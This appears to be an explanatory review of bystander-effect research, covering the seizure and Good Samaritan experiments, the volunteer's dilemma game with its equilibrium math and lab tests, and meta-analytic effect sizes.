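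The seizure experiment cannot show whether people share out the duty to help, share out the blame, or assume that someone has already acted. Bickman argues against the blame explanation. Participants who wanted to share the blame should have been relieved when the experimenter walked in knowing nothing, because that meant the other listener had done nothing either. Instead, those who had not helped were upset. This is suggestive, but a person could want to share the guilt and still be horrified that nobody had helped. The six who expected the other woman to report the accident seem to have assumed that someone else would deal with it. That assumption is more a guess about what other people will do, and sometimes a correct one, than a weakening of conscience.

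*Young Children Show the Bystander Effect in Helping Situations* (Plötner and Over, 2015) supports the same general idea with an experiment on five-year-olds. An adult spilled colored water across a table, out of reach of the paper towels. Of 20 children who were alone with her, 19 brought her a towel. When two other children sat by without helping, 11 of 20 did. When a cardboard wall fenced the other two in, 19 did. About half of the children who were alone or whose companions were fenced in said afterwards that helping had been their job, compared with 12 percent of those whose companions were free to move.

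Plötner and Over conclude that the children were responding to responsibility and not to the others' calm, because they glanced at the others about equally often whether or not the wall was there. This inference is a little hasty, because a child could learn different things from the same glance. Another child who could get up and doesn't may seem to think that no help is necessary, whereas one behind a wall has no choice. The intercom experiments are stronger evidence, at least in the versions where the other listener was silent and out of sight.

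### Experts, men and personality

According to Bickman, Darley had expected a woman to leave the emergency to the other listener if he was a man, and even more so if he was medically trained. Darley and Latané tested this in groups with two listeners and found no sign of it. By the end of the fit, 62 percent of women had responded, whether the other listener's voice was male or female. When the voice belonged to a premedical student who said he sometimes worked in the emergency wards at Bellevue Hospital, all five participants responded, though a sample that small is compatible with a true rate as low as 48 percent. Their explanation was that anybody can fetch an experimenter, with or without medical training. This is plausible, but five participants are too few to establish it.

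They also found that men responded about as fast as women. But all 13 men believed that there was one other listener. Since none thought he was alone, the experiment cannot show whether the presence of others slowed men down. Schwartz and Clausen (1970), in *Responsibility, norms, and helping in an emergency*, repeated the seizure study with 179 students and found that the presence of other bystanders slowed women but not men. A medically competent bystander slowed the women further, contrary to the earlier result. The famous 1968 percentages come only from women, so they may not apply equally to everyone.

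The null results for personality have strongly influenced how people interpret the experiment. Participants filled in scales measuring Machiavellianism, authoritarianism, alienation, need for approval and acceptance of social responsibility, and none of these predicted how fast they reported the seizure. Of 16 personal characteristics, only the size of the community where someone grew up was related to speed, with people from larger places responding more slowly (a correlation of −0.26). With 16 tests at the usual 5 percent threshold, the odds are better than even that at least one would look significant by chance, so this is weak evidence that growing up in a larger place makes people slower to respond.

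The absence of other correlations should also be interpreted cautiously. With about 63 people, a correlation must reach roughly 0.25 to be statistically significant, so a modest influence of personality could easily go undetected. Participants also completed the scales after the emergency, when some had just discovered that they had left a stranger to choke, which may have affected their answers about social responsibility. The results make it unlikely that the non-helpers were a distinct type of callous person, but they do not show that character is irrelevant.

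The participants who did not report the seizure still seemed concerned about the victim. When the experimenter came in to end the session, they often asked whether he was all right and whether anyone was taking care of him. Many had trembling hands and sweating palms, and they seemed, if anything, more upset than those who had reported it. Darley and Latané thought that these women were still undecided about whether to act, torn between the guilt of abandoning the victim and the fear of overreacting, spoiling the experiment or breaking everyone's anonymity. A sole listener could resolve this conflict easily because the victim plainly depended on her. When there were other listeners, doing nothing was easier but still uncomfortable.

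This is the experimenters' impression, not a measurement, and the comparison with those who reported the fit is a little unfair, since they had already acted on their worry while the others had sat with it for six minutes. Still, people whose hands are shaking don't seem apathetic. Their distress also suggests they weren't sure another listener had gone for help, because a woman who was sure of that would have had little reason to ask whether anyone was looking after him.

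## The volunteer's dilemma

Some of the women in Bickman's experiment left it to the other listener to report the accident. If every listener does that, nobody reports it. In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, the sociologist Andreas Diekmann (1985) turned this problem into a game that can be used to calculate how often people who fully understand an emergency will still fail to act.

### The game

Suppose n people each decide, without knowing what the others will do, whether to act. Acting costs c. If at least one person acts, all n of them gain b, which is larger than c. Each person therefore ends up with:

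- b − c by acting, whatever the others do
- b by doing nothing, if someone else acts
- 0 if nobody acts

The situation in the smoky waiting room was roughly a volunteer's dilemma. If one student had reported the smoke, all three would have been protected from a fire, and the drawbacks for that student were a short walk and perhaps some embarrassment. A woman who heard a stranger having a seizure had nothing material to gain by helping, so for her b has to stand for how much she cared that he got help.

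In the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known model of failed cooperation, each person does best by holding back, whatever the others do. In the volunteer's dilemma, a person should hold back if they know someone else will act, and act if they know nobody else will. The game therefore has n stable outcomes in which exactly one person acts and no one would do better by switching. But Diekmann (1993) notes that groups usually cannot reach one of these outcomes without coordination, because when strangers are all in the same position, nothing determines which of them should act.

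That leaves the outcome in which everyone follows the same rule and acts with the same probability. It is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own behavior. The derivation takes a few lines:

1. Let q be the probability that any one person abstains.
2. A person who acts gets b − c for certain.
3. A person who abstains gets b unless all n − 1 others abstain too, which happens with probability q^(n−1). On average, abstaining is worth b(1 − q^(n−1)).
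4. These two values must be equal. If acting paid better, everyone would act, and then each person would do better to leave it to the others. If abstaining paid better, nobody would act, and then each person would do better to step in.
5. Setting b − c = b(1 − q^(n−1)) gives q^(n−1) = c/b, so each person abstains with probability q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)).
6. Nobody acts with probability q^n = (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

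A lone person simply compares b − c with nothing and always acts. If acting costs a quarter of what it gains, so that c/b = 0.25, the results are:

| People | Chance that each acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| 38 | 0.04 | 0.24 |

The last column shows a surprising result: adding people doesn't make up for each person acting less often. Step 5 explains why. The chance that all the *others* abstain is always c/b, or 25 percent, because at that risk a person does equally well by acting or abstaining. As the group grows, each person abstains just often enough to keep that chance the same. The group fails only if the remaining person abstains too, and the chance of that climbs toward 1 as the group grows. The failure rate therefore climbs toward 25 percent and stays close to it, even for a crowd of a million.

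The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that larger groups are worse at providing what their members all want. *Let George Do It*, a paper on the same game, credits Diekmann with capturing this problem in a simple model. People in the group don't even benefit from having others around, because each gets b − c on average, the same as they would have got by doing the job themselves.

Every player in this game knows that there is an emergency and that one person could end it. Calm faces can't mislead them, because they can't see one another, and they can't look foolish, because acting is plainly worthwhile. They aren't callous either, since each would act if alone. Yet in a group of five, nobody acts 18 percent of the time, so a group's inaction is weak evidence about what its members believe.

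Diekmann links the game to diffusion of responsibility, but the players needn't feel any less obliged to help.

### Whether larger groups fail more often

People don't decide at random whether to help, but the equilibrium probabilities can also describe a population in which some people act and others don't. The equilibrium predicts that in a larger group, each person is less likely to act and the group is more likely to have no volunteer. Experiments support the first prediction fairly well but contradict the second.

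Franzen (1995), in *Group Size and One-Shot Collective Action*, tested the game at a cost of 50 and a benefit of 100. Each of the 203 participants made one decision, on a questionnaire, for a group size between 2 and 101. Goeree and Holt (2005), in *An Explanation of Anomalous Behavior in Models of Political Participation*, list the results, shown here beside the equilibrium for c/b = 0.5.

| People | Each acts, in equilibrium | Each acts, observed | Nobody acts, in equilibrium | Nobody acts, at the observed rate |
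|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 65% | 25% | 12% |
| 3 | 29% | 58% | 35% | 7% |
| 5 | 16% | 43% | 42% | 6% |
| 7 | 11% | 25% | 45% | 13% |
| 9 | 8% | 35% | 46% | 2% |
| 21 | 3% | 30% | 48% | under 0.1% |
| 51 | 1% | 20% | 49% | under 0.1% |
| 101 | 0.7% | 35% | 50% | under 0.1% |

The figures in the last column come from applying the group formula to the observed individual rates, not from counting real groups. With about 25 people for each group size, the rise from 20 to 35 percent at the bottom of the table could easily be chance, but the gap between 35 percent and 0.7 percent could not. People in large groups volunteered far more often than the equilibrium predicts, and at those rates a large group would almost always have at least one volunteer.

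*Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) reports the largest of these tests, in which 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia played once for real money. One volunteer was enough to secure 10 euros for everyone in the group, and each volunteer paid either 5 or 8 euros. At the lower cost, 31 percent volunteered in groups of three, 20 percent in groups of 15, 23 percent in a group of 39 and 21 percent in a group of about 100. The rate was therefore similar in all groups of 15 or more. Each of those groups had at least one volunteer, while a third of the groups of three had none.

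People who play only once may not have had time to learn to free ride. In *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) had participants repeat the game 20 times in groups of 2, 3, 6, 9 or 12, with payoffs equivalent to the worked case of c/b = 0.25. Individuals volunteered less often as groups grew, but the share of groups with no volunteer also fell. *Application*, a chapter of an online statistics text, refits their data and estimates that each person volunteered about 67 percent of the time in pairs, 31 percent in groups of six and 20 percent in groups of 12. If people chose independently, those rates would leave 11 percent of pairs, 11 percent of groups of six and 7 percent of groups of 12 without a volunteer. The equilibrium predicts 6, 19 and 22 percent.

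Goeree and Holt explain this with noise. In their *quantal response equilibrium*, people usually choose the option with the higher payoff but sometimes choose the other, more often when the difference is small. The noise could be carelessness, or a motive such as kindness that the payoffs leave out. It pulls everyone toward a fifty-fifty choice, which raises the volunteering rate in large groups, where the Nash equilibrium rate is close to zero. Because a person who volunteers needlessly loses at most c, each person's chance of volunteering stays above some minimum however large the group is, so with enough people somebody almost certainly volunteers.

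This fits the data well, although it is easier to fit data with a model that treats every unlisted motive as noise than with one that specifies each motive. Goeree and colleagues also found that participants differed from each other more than this simple model allows.

*The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect* (Campos-Mercade, 2020) argues that such differences are the main reason larger groups do better. In its experiment, 80 people sat at separate computers in Copenhagen, 56 of them as bystanders and the rest as victims. A victim started with 20 points and lost one every second until someone helped. Each bystander had 24 points and chose in advance how many seconds to wait before helping if nobody else had. The first to help lost 4 points. Bystanders knew exactly what the victim was losing, so they had no doubt that the victim needed help.

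| Bystanders | Chose to help at once | Chose never to help | Victims who got help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 25% | 75% |
| 2 | 18% | 29% | 93% |
| 4 | 11% | 35% | 98% |

This bystander effect occurs in a situation with no ambiguity, and it mostly affects timing. Most people in groups were still willing to help, but they waited to see whether somebody else would pay first. Campos-Mercade takes this as evidence for strategic waiting over diffusion of responsibility, arguing that a person who feels less responsible should refuse rather than delay. The argument is good but not conclusive, because someone who feels less guilty about the victim's losses might also be more willing to let them grow. Some bystanders chose to help only after 16 to 19 seconds, when they would pay 4 points to save the victim at most 4. Campos-Mercade suggests that they wanted to think of themselves as people who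 would help, but hoped not to have to.

The victims did better in larger groups because roughly 30 percent of bystanders would never help. The chance that a victim has only unwilling bystanders is 30 percent with one bystander, 9 percent with two and under 1 percent with four. *Are Victims Truly Worse Off in the Presence of Bystanders?* reports the same pattern in dictator games, in which one person decides how much money to share with another. People gave less when others could also give, yet the recipients ended up better off.

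These players could not see each other, so the results apply more to the seizure experiment than to the smoke experiment. Strategic waiting by itself also looks like a poor explanation for the smoke study. The groups of three at Columbia failed in five cases out of eight, and in equilibrium they would fail that often only if c were about 73 percent of b. Kopányi-Peuker's groups of three did fail nearly that often, 59 percent of the time, when volunteering cost 8 of the 10 euros. But walking to an office is much less bad than burning to death. The students could have put c that close to b only if they found reporting the smoke very embarrassing or thought a fire unlikely, and the game leaves out both of those explanations.

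### Costs, secrets and waiting

Real bystanders differ in how much they would lose by helping. A strong swimmer risks less than a weak one by jumping into a river, but in the mixed equilibrium the weak swimmer is more likely to jump, contrary to common sense. Suppose that acting would take away 10 percent of the benefit for Ann and 50 percent for Ben. Ann is indifferent between acting and abstaining only if Ben abstains 10 percent of the time, and Ben is indifferent only if Ann abstains 50 percent of the time. So Ben acts 90 percent of the time and Ann only half the time.

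People mostly don't behave this way. Kopányi-Peuker cites an experiment by Healy and Pate, with groups of two and six, in which people volunteered less the more it cost them. A visible difference in costs may instead help a group settle on one of the stable outcomes in which a single person acts, because everyone can see who ought to do it. The risk is that people will disagree about who that is.

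If costs are private, the prediction for large groups can reverse. Suppose each person's cost is known only to them and is equally likely to be anything from zero to the benefit, b. In equilibrium, people act if their cost is below some cutoff k. A person at the cutoff is indifferent between acting and not acting, so (1 − k/b)^(n−1) = k/b. The cutoff is 50 percent of the benefit for two people, 38 percent for three and 28 percent for five. The chance that nobody acts is then 25, 24 and 20 percent, and it keeps falling toward zero as the group grows. Each person is still less likely to act in a larger group, but a large group probably contains someone whose cost is close to zero.

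The same model can include people who would never help. Suppose everyone else faces the same cost c and knows what share of the population is unwilling, but not which people are. A very large group still fails to help with probability c/b, while a lone bystander fails with probability equal to the unwilling share. The victim is therefore safer with the crowd if that share is larger than c/b, and with the lone bystander if it is smaller. If c/b is 0.25 and 30 percent of people are unwilling, the victim should prefer the crowd. Campos-Mercade similarly concludes that victims should prefer small groups where almost everyone is willing to help. A companion paper, *When are groups less moral than individuals?* (2020), tests a model comparing groups with individuals on laboratory data and on field experiments about the bystander effect.

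In most emergencies people can also wait and see. Weesie (1994), in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, points out that when players can watch each other, their decision becomes how long to hold out. Campos-Mercade's equilibrium treats every second as a small volunteer's dilemma of its own. Acting still costs c, but waiting one more second puts only a little more at risk. If each bystander loses d when help comes a second later, each acts in any given second with probability:

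1 − (c/(c + d))^(1/(n−1))

If bystanders value the victim's points as much as their own, the experiment fits c = 4 and d = 1. In a given second, each bystander then has a 20 percent chance of acting when there are two and about a 7 percent chance when there are four. The chance that at least one of them acts in that second is 36 percent with two bystanders and 26 percent with four. Somebody almost always acts in the end, so the dilemma mainly causes delay.

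A delay in helping matters little when someone has spilled a drink, but it is disastrous when a man is choking. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which groups of three had two minutes to find a volunteer. About 84 percent of the groups found one, two-thirds of them at the last moment.

Bergstrom (2012), in *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma*, shows that larger groups still fail more often in equilibrium when several people can offer but only one has to do the job. Sharing the job can help if it reduces the burden of volunteering. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) shows that larger groups can succeed more often when that burden falls steeply with each extra volunteer, provided it was low to begin with.

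### Tasks that need many people

One person can phone for an ambulance, but it may take four to lift a car off someone's leg. Raising the number of helpers required changes the volunteer's dilemma more than any difference in the burden of helping does.

When one volunteer is enough, "nobody acts" is never stable, because anyone who expected it would do better to step in. When the task needs three, it is perfectly stable. A person who steps forward alone pays c and achieves nothing. Goeree and Holt show that contributing makes a difference only if a person is pivotal, meaning that exactly one fewer than the required number of others contribute. If a task needs m people out of n, and each of the others contributes with probability p, the chance of being pivotal is:

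C(n−1, m−1) × p^(m−1) × (1 − p)^(n−m)

Here C(n−1, m−1) is the number of ways to choose m − 1 people from the n − 1 others. Contributing is worthwhile when this chance exceeds c/b.

If three of five people have to act and c/b is again 0.25, each person's chance of being pivotal is 6p²(1 − p)², which is above 0.25 only when p is between about 0.29 and 0.71. If people expect each other to contribute less than 29 percent of the time, contributing isn't worth it, so they contribute even less, and the rate falls to zero. If they expect more than 29 percent, the rate settles at 71 percent, and the group succeeds about 86 percent of the time. The same group in the same situation can end up at either rate, depending on what its members believe about each other.

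Confidence that others will act therefore has opposite effects in the two kinds of task. A bystander who could phone an ambulance stays put because someone else will probably do it, while one who would need help to lift a car stays put because nobody else seems to be moving. Seeing a stranger step forward makes the first bystander less likely to act but may prompt the second to help. Explaining why people don't respond to a danger, including any danger from AI, requires knowing which kind of task they think they face.

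There is less experimental evidence on larger tasks. Franzen found that people cooperated less in larger groups in an *assurance game*, where cooperating pays only if others cooperate too. Kopányi-Peuker reports that when Murnighan and colleagues gave students hypothetical situations, more students said they would volunteer as the number of volunteers required went up and the group size stayed fixed. A higher requirement may persuade people that the others can't manage without them, though the students gave up nothing by saying they would volunteer. Goeree and Holt cite a pooled analysis by Croson and Marks, which found that people contribute more when the total value of success is high relative to the minimum total cost of achieving it.

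*Organizing for Collective Action* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024) studies groups that need some fraction of their members to take part, when members don't know how burdensome the others would find it. Even with good organization, a very large group is almost certain either to succeed or to fail, depending on how quickly the required fraction shrinks as the group grows. Ten signatures are easier to find in a city than in a village, but signatures from a tenth of the population may not be. Battaglini and Palfrey also find that organizing helps substantially in finite groups whose chances would otherwise fall toward zero as they grew.

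## Hurry and the Good Samaritan experiment

In the volunteer's dilemma, a person who is alone always acts, because acting leaves them better off than doing nothing. Real people often do nothing even when alone, sometimes because they are supposed to be somewhere else. Darley and Batson studied this in *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973) by sending seminary students past a man slumped in a doorway. Each student passed him alone, so the experiment is evidence about time pressure and not about the effect of other bystanders.

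### The walk between two buildings

In the parable of the Good Samaritan, robbers leave a man half dead on the road from Jerusalem to Jericho. A priest and a Levite, who took part in temple ceremonies, pass him by. A Samaritan, whom they would have regarded as a religious outcast, stops and looks after him. Darley and Batson drew hypotheses from the story. They imagined the priest and the Levite as busy men with religion on their minds and people waiting for them. So they predicted that hurry would make people less likely to help, and that thinking about religion would not make them more likely to.

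Sixty-seven students at Princeton Theological Seminary filled in questionnaires about their religious views. The experimenters reached 47 of them by telephone for a second session and analyzed the results for 40, after dropping four who were suspicious and three whose sessions had gone wrong. In December 1970, each student read a short passage and prepared a talk on it. Some read the parable of the Good Samaritan, and others read about jobs that might suit seminary students. An assistant then said that space was tight, drew a map and sent the student to an office next door to record the talk.

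The assistant's parting words set the level of hurry. He told students in the low-hurry group that it would be a few minutes before anyone was ready for them, and those in the intermediate group that someone was ready now. With students in the high-hurry group, he looked at his watch and said, "Oh, you're late."

The man sat in an alley between the buildings with his head down and his eyes closed. He coughed twice and groaned as the student went by. He told anyone who stopped that he had a respiratory condition, had just taken a pill and would be fine after a rest. The experimenters wanted it to be unclear whether he was ill, drunk or even dangerous.

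Sixteen of the 40 students offered some kind of help, which included telling someone in the next building about him.

| Hurry | Students | Helped | Share | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8 | 5 | 63% | 24% to 91% |
| Intermediate | 22 | 10 | 45% | 24% to 68% |
| High | 10 | 1 | 10% | 0.3% to 45% |

Darley and Batson published percentages and average scores without the group sizes, but only one set of group sizes fits those figures. The intermediate-hurry group is so large because of a mistake in the random assignment.

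The contrast between 63 and 10 percent therefore comes from 18 people. Fisher's exact test comparing the most hurried students with everyone else gives a p-value of about 0.03, but it would have been about 0.15 if one more of the most hurried students had helped. The effect is probably real, though its size is very uncertain.

Ten percent of Columbia students reported the smoke when they sat with two calm actors. The most hurried seminary students helped at the same rate, although they had nobody around them to copy or to leave the job to. So a low rate of helping does not by itself show that bystanders held each other back.

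### Failing to see a problem and deciding to walk on

In interviews after the experiment, almost all of the hurried students said that, on reflection, the man might have needed help. But many apparently hadn't realized this when they were near him. Darley and Batson compared this to what the psychologist Edward Tolman called a "narrowing of the cognitive map", in which people intent on a goal take in less of their surroundings. On this account, these students didn't realize they had a choice to make, so they never decided to abandon him.

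Other students did seem to have chosen not to help. They were agitated and anxious after passing the man, which suggests they thought something might be wrong.

The scores give a rough idea of how common each failure was. A student scored 0 for not recognizing that the man might need help, 1 for recognizing this but not helping, and between 2 and 5 for increasing amounts of help. The averages imply that the ten most hurried students scored seven points in total. The one who helped must have scored two, three or four of those points, so between three and five of the nine who didn't help recognized that the man might need it, and the other four to six did not.

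These numbers are less reliable than they look. The man in the doorway scored the students' behavior, and he could not always tell whether students who walked past had thought he might be ill. In those cases, the experimenters relied on a questionnaire that the students filled in after their talks. As in the smoke and seizure studies, people who had done nothing had a motive to say they hadn't recognized an emergency.

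Even if the students' accounts are accurate, hardly any of them failed at step one, noticing the event. Darley and Batson report that several students on their way to speak about the Good Samaritan stepped over the man, which is hard to do without noticing him. The students who missed the problem saw a man in a doorway but didn't recognize an emergency, which is a failure at step two. The smoke study is better evidence that people can be slow to notice an event, since nobody timed when the seminary students first saw the man.

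### Callous or torn

A student who realized that the man might be ill still had a respectable reason to keep walking, because the experimenter had asked for his help and someone was waiting for him. Darley and Batson concluded that "conflict, rather than callousness" could explain why he didn't stop. Some of the women in Bickman's telepathy experiment were also torn, because they feared ruining the experiment.

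The seminary experiment could not test this explanation properly, because the most hurried students heard both that they were late and that people were expecting them. Batson, Cochran and colleagues (1978), in *Failure to Help When in a Hurry*, separated the two. They sent 40 students to another building to take part in an experiment, telling half of them to hurry. Within each half, some students believed that the experimenter badly needed their results, and others believed that the results were not essential. On the way, each student passed a young man slumped on the stairs, coughing and groaning. The shares who helped were:

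| | In a hurry | Not in a hurry |
|---|---|---|
| Results not essential | 70% | 80% |
| Results essential | 10% | 50% |

Hurry made a large difference to whether people stopped only when being late would have let someone down. When little depended on their arriving, most hurried people stopped, almost as many as among those with time to spare. This suggests that hurried people were not simply callous, since callous people would have walked past in either case.

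Each group had only ten students, so some of these comparisons are shaky. Among the hurried students, the difference between 70 and 10 percent is unlikely to be chance (p is about 0.02). The fall from 50 to 10 percent among students with essential results could more easily be chance (p is about 0.14). But of the 30 students out of 40 who were unhurried, not badly needed, or both, two-thirds helped, which is hard to reconcile with general indifference to a sick stranger.

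The follow-up is weaker evidence about what the students were thinking, because its results fit two explanations. A student who believed the experimenter badly needed him may have weighed that duty against helping the man on the stairs and chosen the duty, or he may have been so preoccupied with the duty that he barely thought about the man.

In both experiments the appointment was definite, though objectively not very important. A known person expected the student at a known place and time, while the man's need was uncertain and nobody had asked the student to deal with it. A release date at an AI company may similarly be much more definite than the danger the release might create.

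More recent work also suggests that what else people could do with their time matters more than haste itself. *Nonzero-Sum Time Perception Is Associated with Greater Willingness to Help* describes experiments in which people became more willing to help a friend after recalling an occasion when time had not seemed zero-sum, so that giving time to others did not have to mean losing their own. Helping a friend is quite different from stopping for a stranger who may be drunk, but the result fits the idea that people hold back because of what they would have to give up to help.

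Rushing people into a decision seems to have much less effect. An earlier study found that people who had to decide quickly cooperated more than people who had to wait, the opposite of what the seminary experiment might lead one to expect. According to the Association for Psychological Science, when many laboratories tried to replicate the study, the pattern reappeared only if the researchers excluded the roughly 65 percent of participants who had not kept to the time limits. With everyone included, time pressure had little or no effect on cooperation.

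The practical advice depends on which explanation is right. Lyons-Padilla, in a summary for Stanford University's SPARQ website, recommends reducing time pressure, because unhurried people notice more and don't have to choose between helping and their other goals. If hurried people fail to help mainly because of conflicting duties, telling them that nobody will mind if they are late might be just as effective.

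### Whether the parable made a difference

Ten of the 19 students who were about to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan helped, or 53 percent, compared with 6 of the 21 who had the passage about jobs, or 29 percent. These data don't support the best-known claim about the experiment, which is that students about to speak on the parable were no more likely to help.

This difference was not statistically significant. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.20, and Darley and Batson's analysis of the graded scores implies about 0.11. Darley and Batson had predicted that the topic would make no difference, and they treated the lack of significance as confirmation. They wrote that "Thinking about the Good Samaritan did not increase helping behavior", although they acknowledged that the results leaned toward an increase.

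With 40 students, a null result is poor evidence that the parable had no effect. The counts are compatible with any effect from a decrease in helping of about 6 percentage points to an increase of about 49. The experimenters would have needed roughly 130 students to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference between 53 and 29 percent.

Greenwald (1975), in *Does the Good Samaritan Parable Increase Helping?*, reanalyzed the results with Bayesian methods, which measure how far data should shift belief from one hypothesis to another. He concluded that the results should make people more confident that the parable increases helping.

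One hypothesis is that both groups help at the same rate, and another is that the parable group helps at a higher rate. If all the rates each hypothesis allows are equally likely beforehand, the observed counts are about 2.2 times as probable under the second hypothesis as under the first. Someone who started out undecided between the two should end up about 69 percent confident that the parable increases helping, which is a modest shift in the opposite direction from the famous conclusion.

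*Good Samaritans in experiments*, a blog post on the study's statistics, also argues that failing to reject the null hypothesis does not prove it. But the post then concludes that preparing the talk does make people more likely to help, which overstates the evidence in the other direction.

The average scores hint that a moral reminder may work until someone is late, but the test for such a pattern was far from significant. Among students with time to spare, those with the parable averaged 3.8 out of 5 and those with the jobs passage 1.7, but these averages come from only five and three students. Among the most hurried, the averages were 1.0 and 0.5, and only four of these students were to speak on the parable.

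A later paper, *Who helps the samaritan?* (2015), found that reminders of benevolence had mixed effects. Christian undergraduates read either verses about benevolence, attributed to the Bible or to American statesmen, or quotations on other subjects. They then had a chance to pick up envelopes dropped by a confederate, who sometimes wore a hijab. What they had read made no difference when she wasn't wearing one, but when she was, those who had read about benevolence were more likely to help than those who had read the other quotations. So reminders may matter most where people would otherwise be reluctant to help, and they also worked when attributed to statesmen.

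### Religion and the style of helping

Darley and Batson also expected the way a student was religious to affect whether they helped. They used the questionnaires to build three scales, which measured religion as a means to other ends, as an end in itself, and as a quest for meaning. None of the scales predicted who would help.

As with personality in the seizure experiment, the sample was too small to rule out a modest influence. The results also can't show whether religious people help more than others, because all of the participants were training at the same Protestant seminary.

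Religious outlook did seem to be related to how students helped. Some helpers would not leave the man alone, even when he repeatedly assured them that he was fine. They wanted to take him for coffee, for example, or tell him about the strength to be found in Christ, and he grew increasingly panicky that the next student would arrive. Students with strongly orthodox beliefs were more likely to insist on helping like this, while those who saw religion as a quest were more likely to accept his assurances.

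Darley and Batson first called the insistent style rigid, then wondered whether it was merely different. They suggested that people decide instantly whether to help, which leaves little room for personality, but have more time to choose how. The idea is sensible, but they arrived at it after seeing the data, and the evidence comes from only 16 helpers and many statistical tests.

### Replication

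No direct replication of the seminary experiment appears in FLoRA Replication Atlas' *Studies published in the 1970s*, FORRT's list of 64 studies and the attempts to repeat them. The atlas is incomplete, and the absence isn't evidence of a failed replication. The closest check on the effect of hurry is therefore the 1978 follow-up, which had its own 40 students. Both experiments found that hurried people with somebody waiting for them rarely stopped, but each finding is based on ten people, one of whom helped.

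Reading about the experiment may do little to change how people explain inaction. Pietromonaco and Nisbett (1982), in *Swimming Upstream against the Fundamental Attribution Error*, tested whether people who had read about it would see hurry as an important influence on helping in similar situations, and found that they generalized only weakly from it. The fundamental attribution error is the habit of explaining what people do by their character rather than their circumstances, as commentators did when they called the Genovese witnesses apathetic.

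## What the pooled studies show about danger, ambiguity and group size

The smoke, seizure and seminary experiments had so few people in each condition that the size of their effects is very uncertain. A *meta-analysis* combines the results of many studies to get a more precise estimate. It can also compare different kinds of study to look for *moderators*, which are factors that strengthen, weaken or reverse an effect. The two main reviews of the bystander effect, published in 1981 and 2011, both found that people are less likely to help when others are present, but the average effect is much smaller than the one in the smoke-filled room experiment.

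### One bystander or several

In 1981 Latané and Steve Nida reviewed the research that had followed the first experiments. According to Barleben and O’Mahony, the review found that people helped more often when alone in 48 of 56 comparisons. About 75 percent helped when alone, compared with fewer than 53 percent in company. If company made no difference, a split as lopsided as 48 to 8 would occur by chance less than once in ten million tries.

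Those are individual response rates. Latané and Nida also compared the victim's chances of getting help, and concluded that victims were generally better off with a single bystander. Stalder found a mistake in their figures. For 23 comparisons under restricted communication, they had reported that victims got help from 84 percent of lone bystanders and 89 percent of groups, not a significant difference. They had apparently divided the sum of 24 lone-bystander figures by 23. The correct average was 82 percent, and the difference between 82 and 89 percent is significant (p < 0.03). Nida confirmed the correction. So when bystanders were cut off from each other, victims were slightly more likely to get help from a group.

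Stalder also calculated how the victim's chance of getting help varied with the number of bystanders. The table gives the average chance that at least one person helped, followed in parentheses by the number of results averaged.

| Bystanders | In contact, all naive participants | In contact with confederates | Cut off from each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% (32) | 80% (17) | 80% (13) |
| 2 | 51% (24) | 68% (22) | 87% (10) |
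| 3 | 49% (4) | 63% (6) | 91% (4) |
| 4 | – | 86% (3) | 84% (3) |
| 5 | 58% (4) | 99% (1) | 93% (5) |
| 8 | – | – | 99% (1) |

The victim's chances of getting help rose with group size when bystanders were cut off from each other (a correlation of 0.34). When bystanders could see or talk to each other, the correlations were close to zero (−0.03 with confederates and −0.05 with naive participants).

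The rise in the last column is compatible with a strong bystander effect. If five people act independently, each needs only a 41 percent chance of acting, about half the rate for people alone, to give a 93 percent chance that someone helps. Diffusion of responsibility should be the only process operating here, so Stalder suggests that it may be too weak by itself to cancel out the advantage of having more people present.

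One weakness of these group figures is that the experiments in which bystanders were cut off from each other had only one real participant at a time, so Latané and Nida estimated what a real group would have done by applying the group formula to the individual response rates. But Stalder found the same pattern in three studies of email and online requests for help, two of which used real groups.

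The near-zero correlations for people in contact are harder to interpret. With confederates, the victim's chances of being helped fall from 80 to 63 percent as the group grows from one to three, then rise to 86 and 99 percent in larger groups. The last two figures are based on only four results, which come from different experiments whose emergencies may have been easier to recognize. Latané and Nida avoided this problem by comparing lone people and groups who faced the same emergency, and found that groups in contact did significantly worse.

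Stalder objects that their test lumps together groups of every size, which throws away information. This criticism is fair if the question is whether five bystanders are worse than two. For whether several are worse than one, it seems more important that everyone faced the same emergency. Even this result is not very secure, because when each comparison is weighted by its number of participants, groups overall do as well as lone bystanders or slightly better. The victim probably gains nothing from extra bystanders who can watch each other, and may lose a little.

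These averages cover groups of at most eight people, and even that figure was inferred from a study that described the other bystanders only as "many". The review therefore offers little guidance about 38 neighbors, and even less about a whole population.

### The size of the effect

Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, pooled 105 effect sizes from over 7,700 participants, using research from the 1960s to 2010. They measured the effect with *Hedges' g*, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations. For something like the amount of help people give, the formula is:

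g = J × (average in company − average alone) / pooled standard deviation

J is a correction that shrinks the estimate slightly, because small samples tend to exaggerate differences. With N participants in total, J is about 1 − 3/(4N − 9). Fischer and colleagues found an overall g of −0.35, where the minus sign means that people helped less when others were present. Psychologists conventionally call an effect of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

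A standard deviation of helping is hard to picture, but g can be converted into percentages. Suppose that 75 percent of people act when alone, as they did in the smoke study:

1. The odds of acting alone are 0.75/0.25, or 3.
2. Multiplying g by π/√3, which is about 1.81, turns it into a change in the logarithm of the odds: −0.35 × 1.81 ≈ −0.63.
3. Since e^−0.63 is about 0.53, company multiplies the odds by 0.53, which brings them down from 3 to 1.59.
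4. Odds of 1.59 correspond to a probability of 1.59/2.59, or about 61 percent.

So the average effect would cut the share of people who act from 75 to 61 percent. If half of people acted when alone, it would cut the share to about 35 percent.

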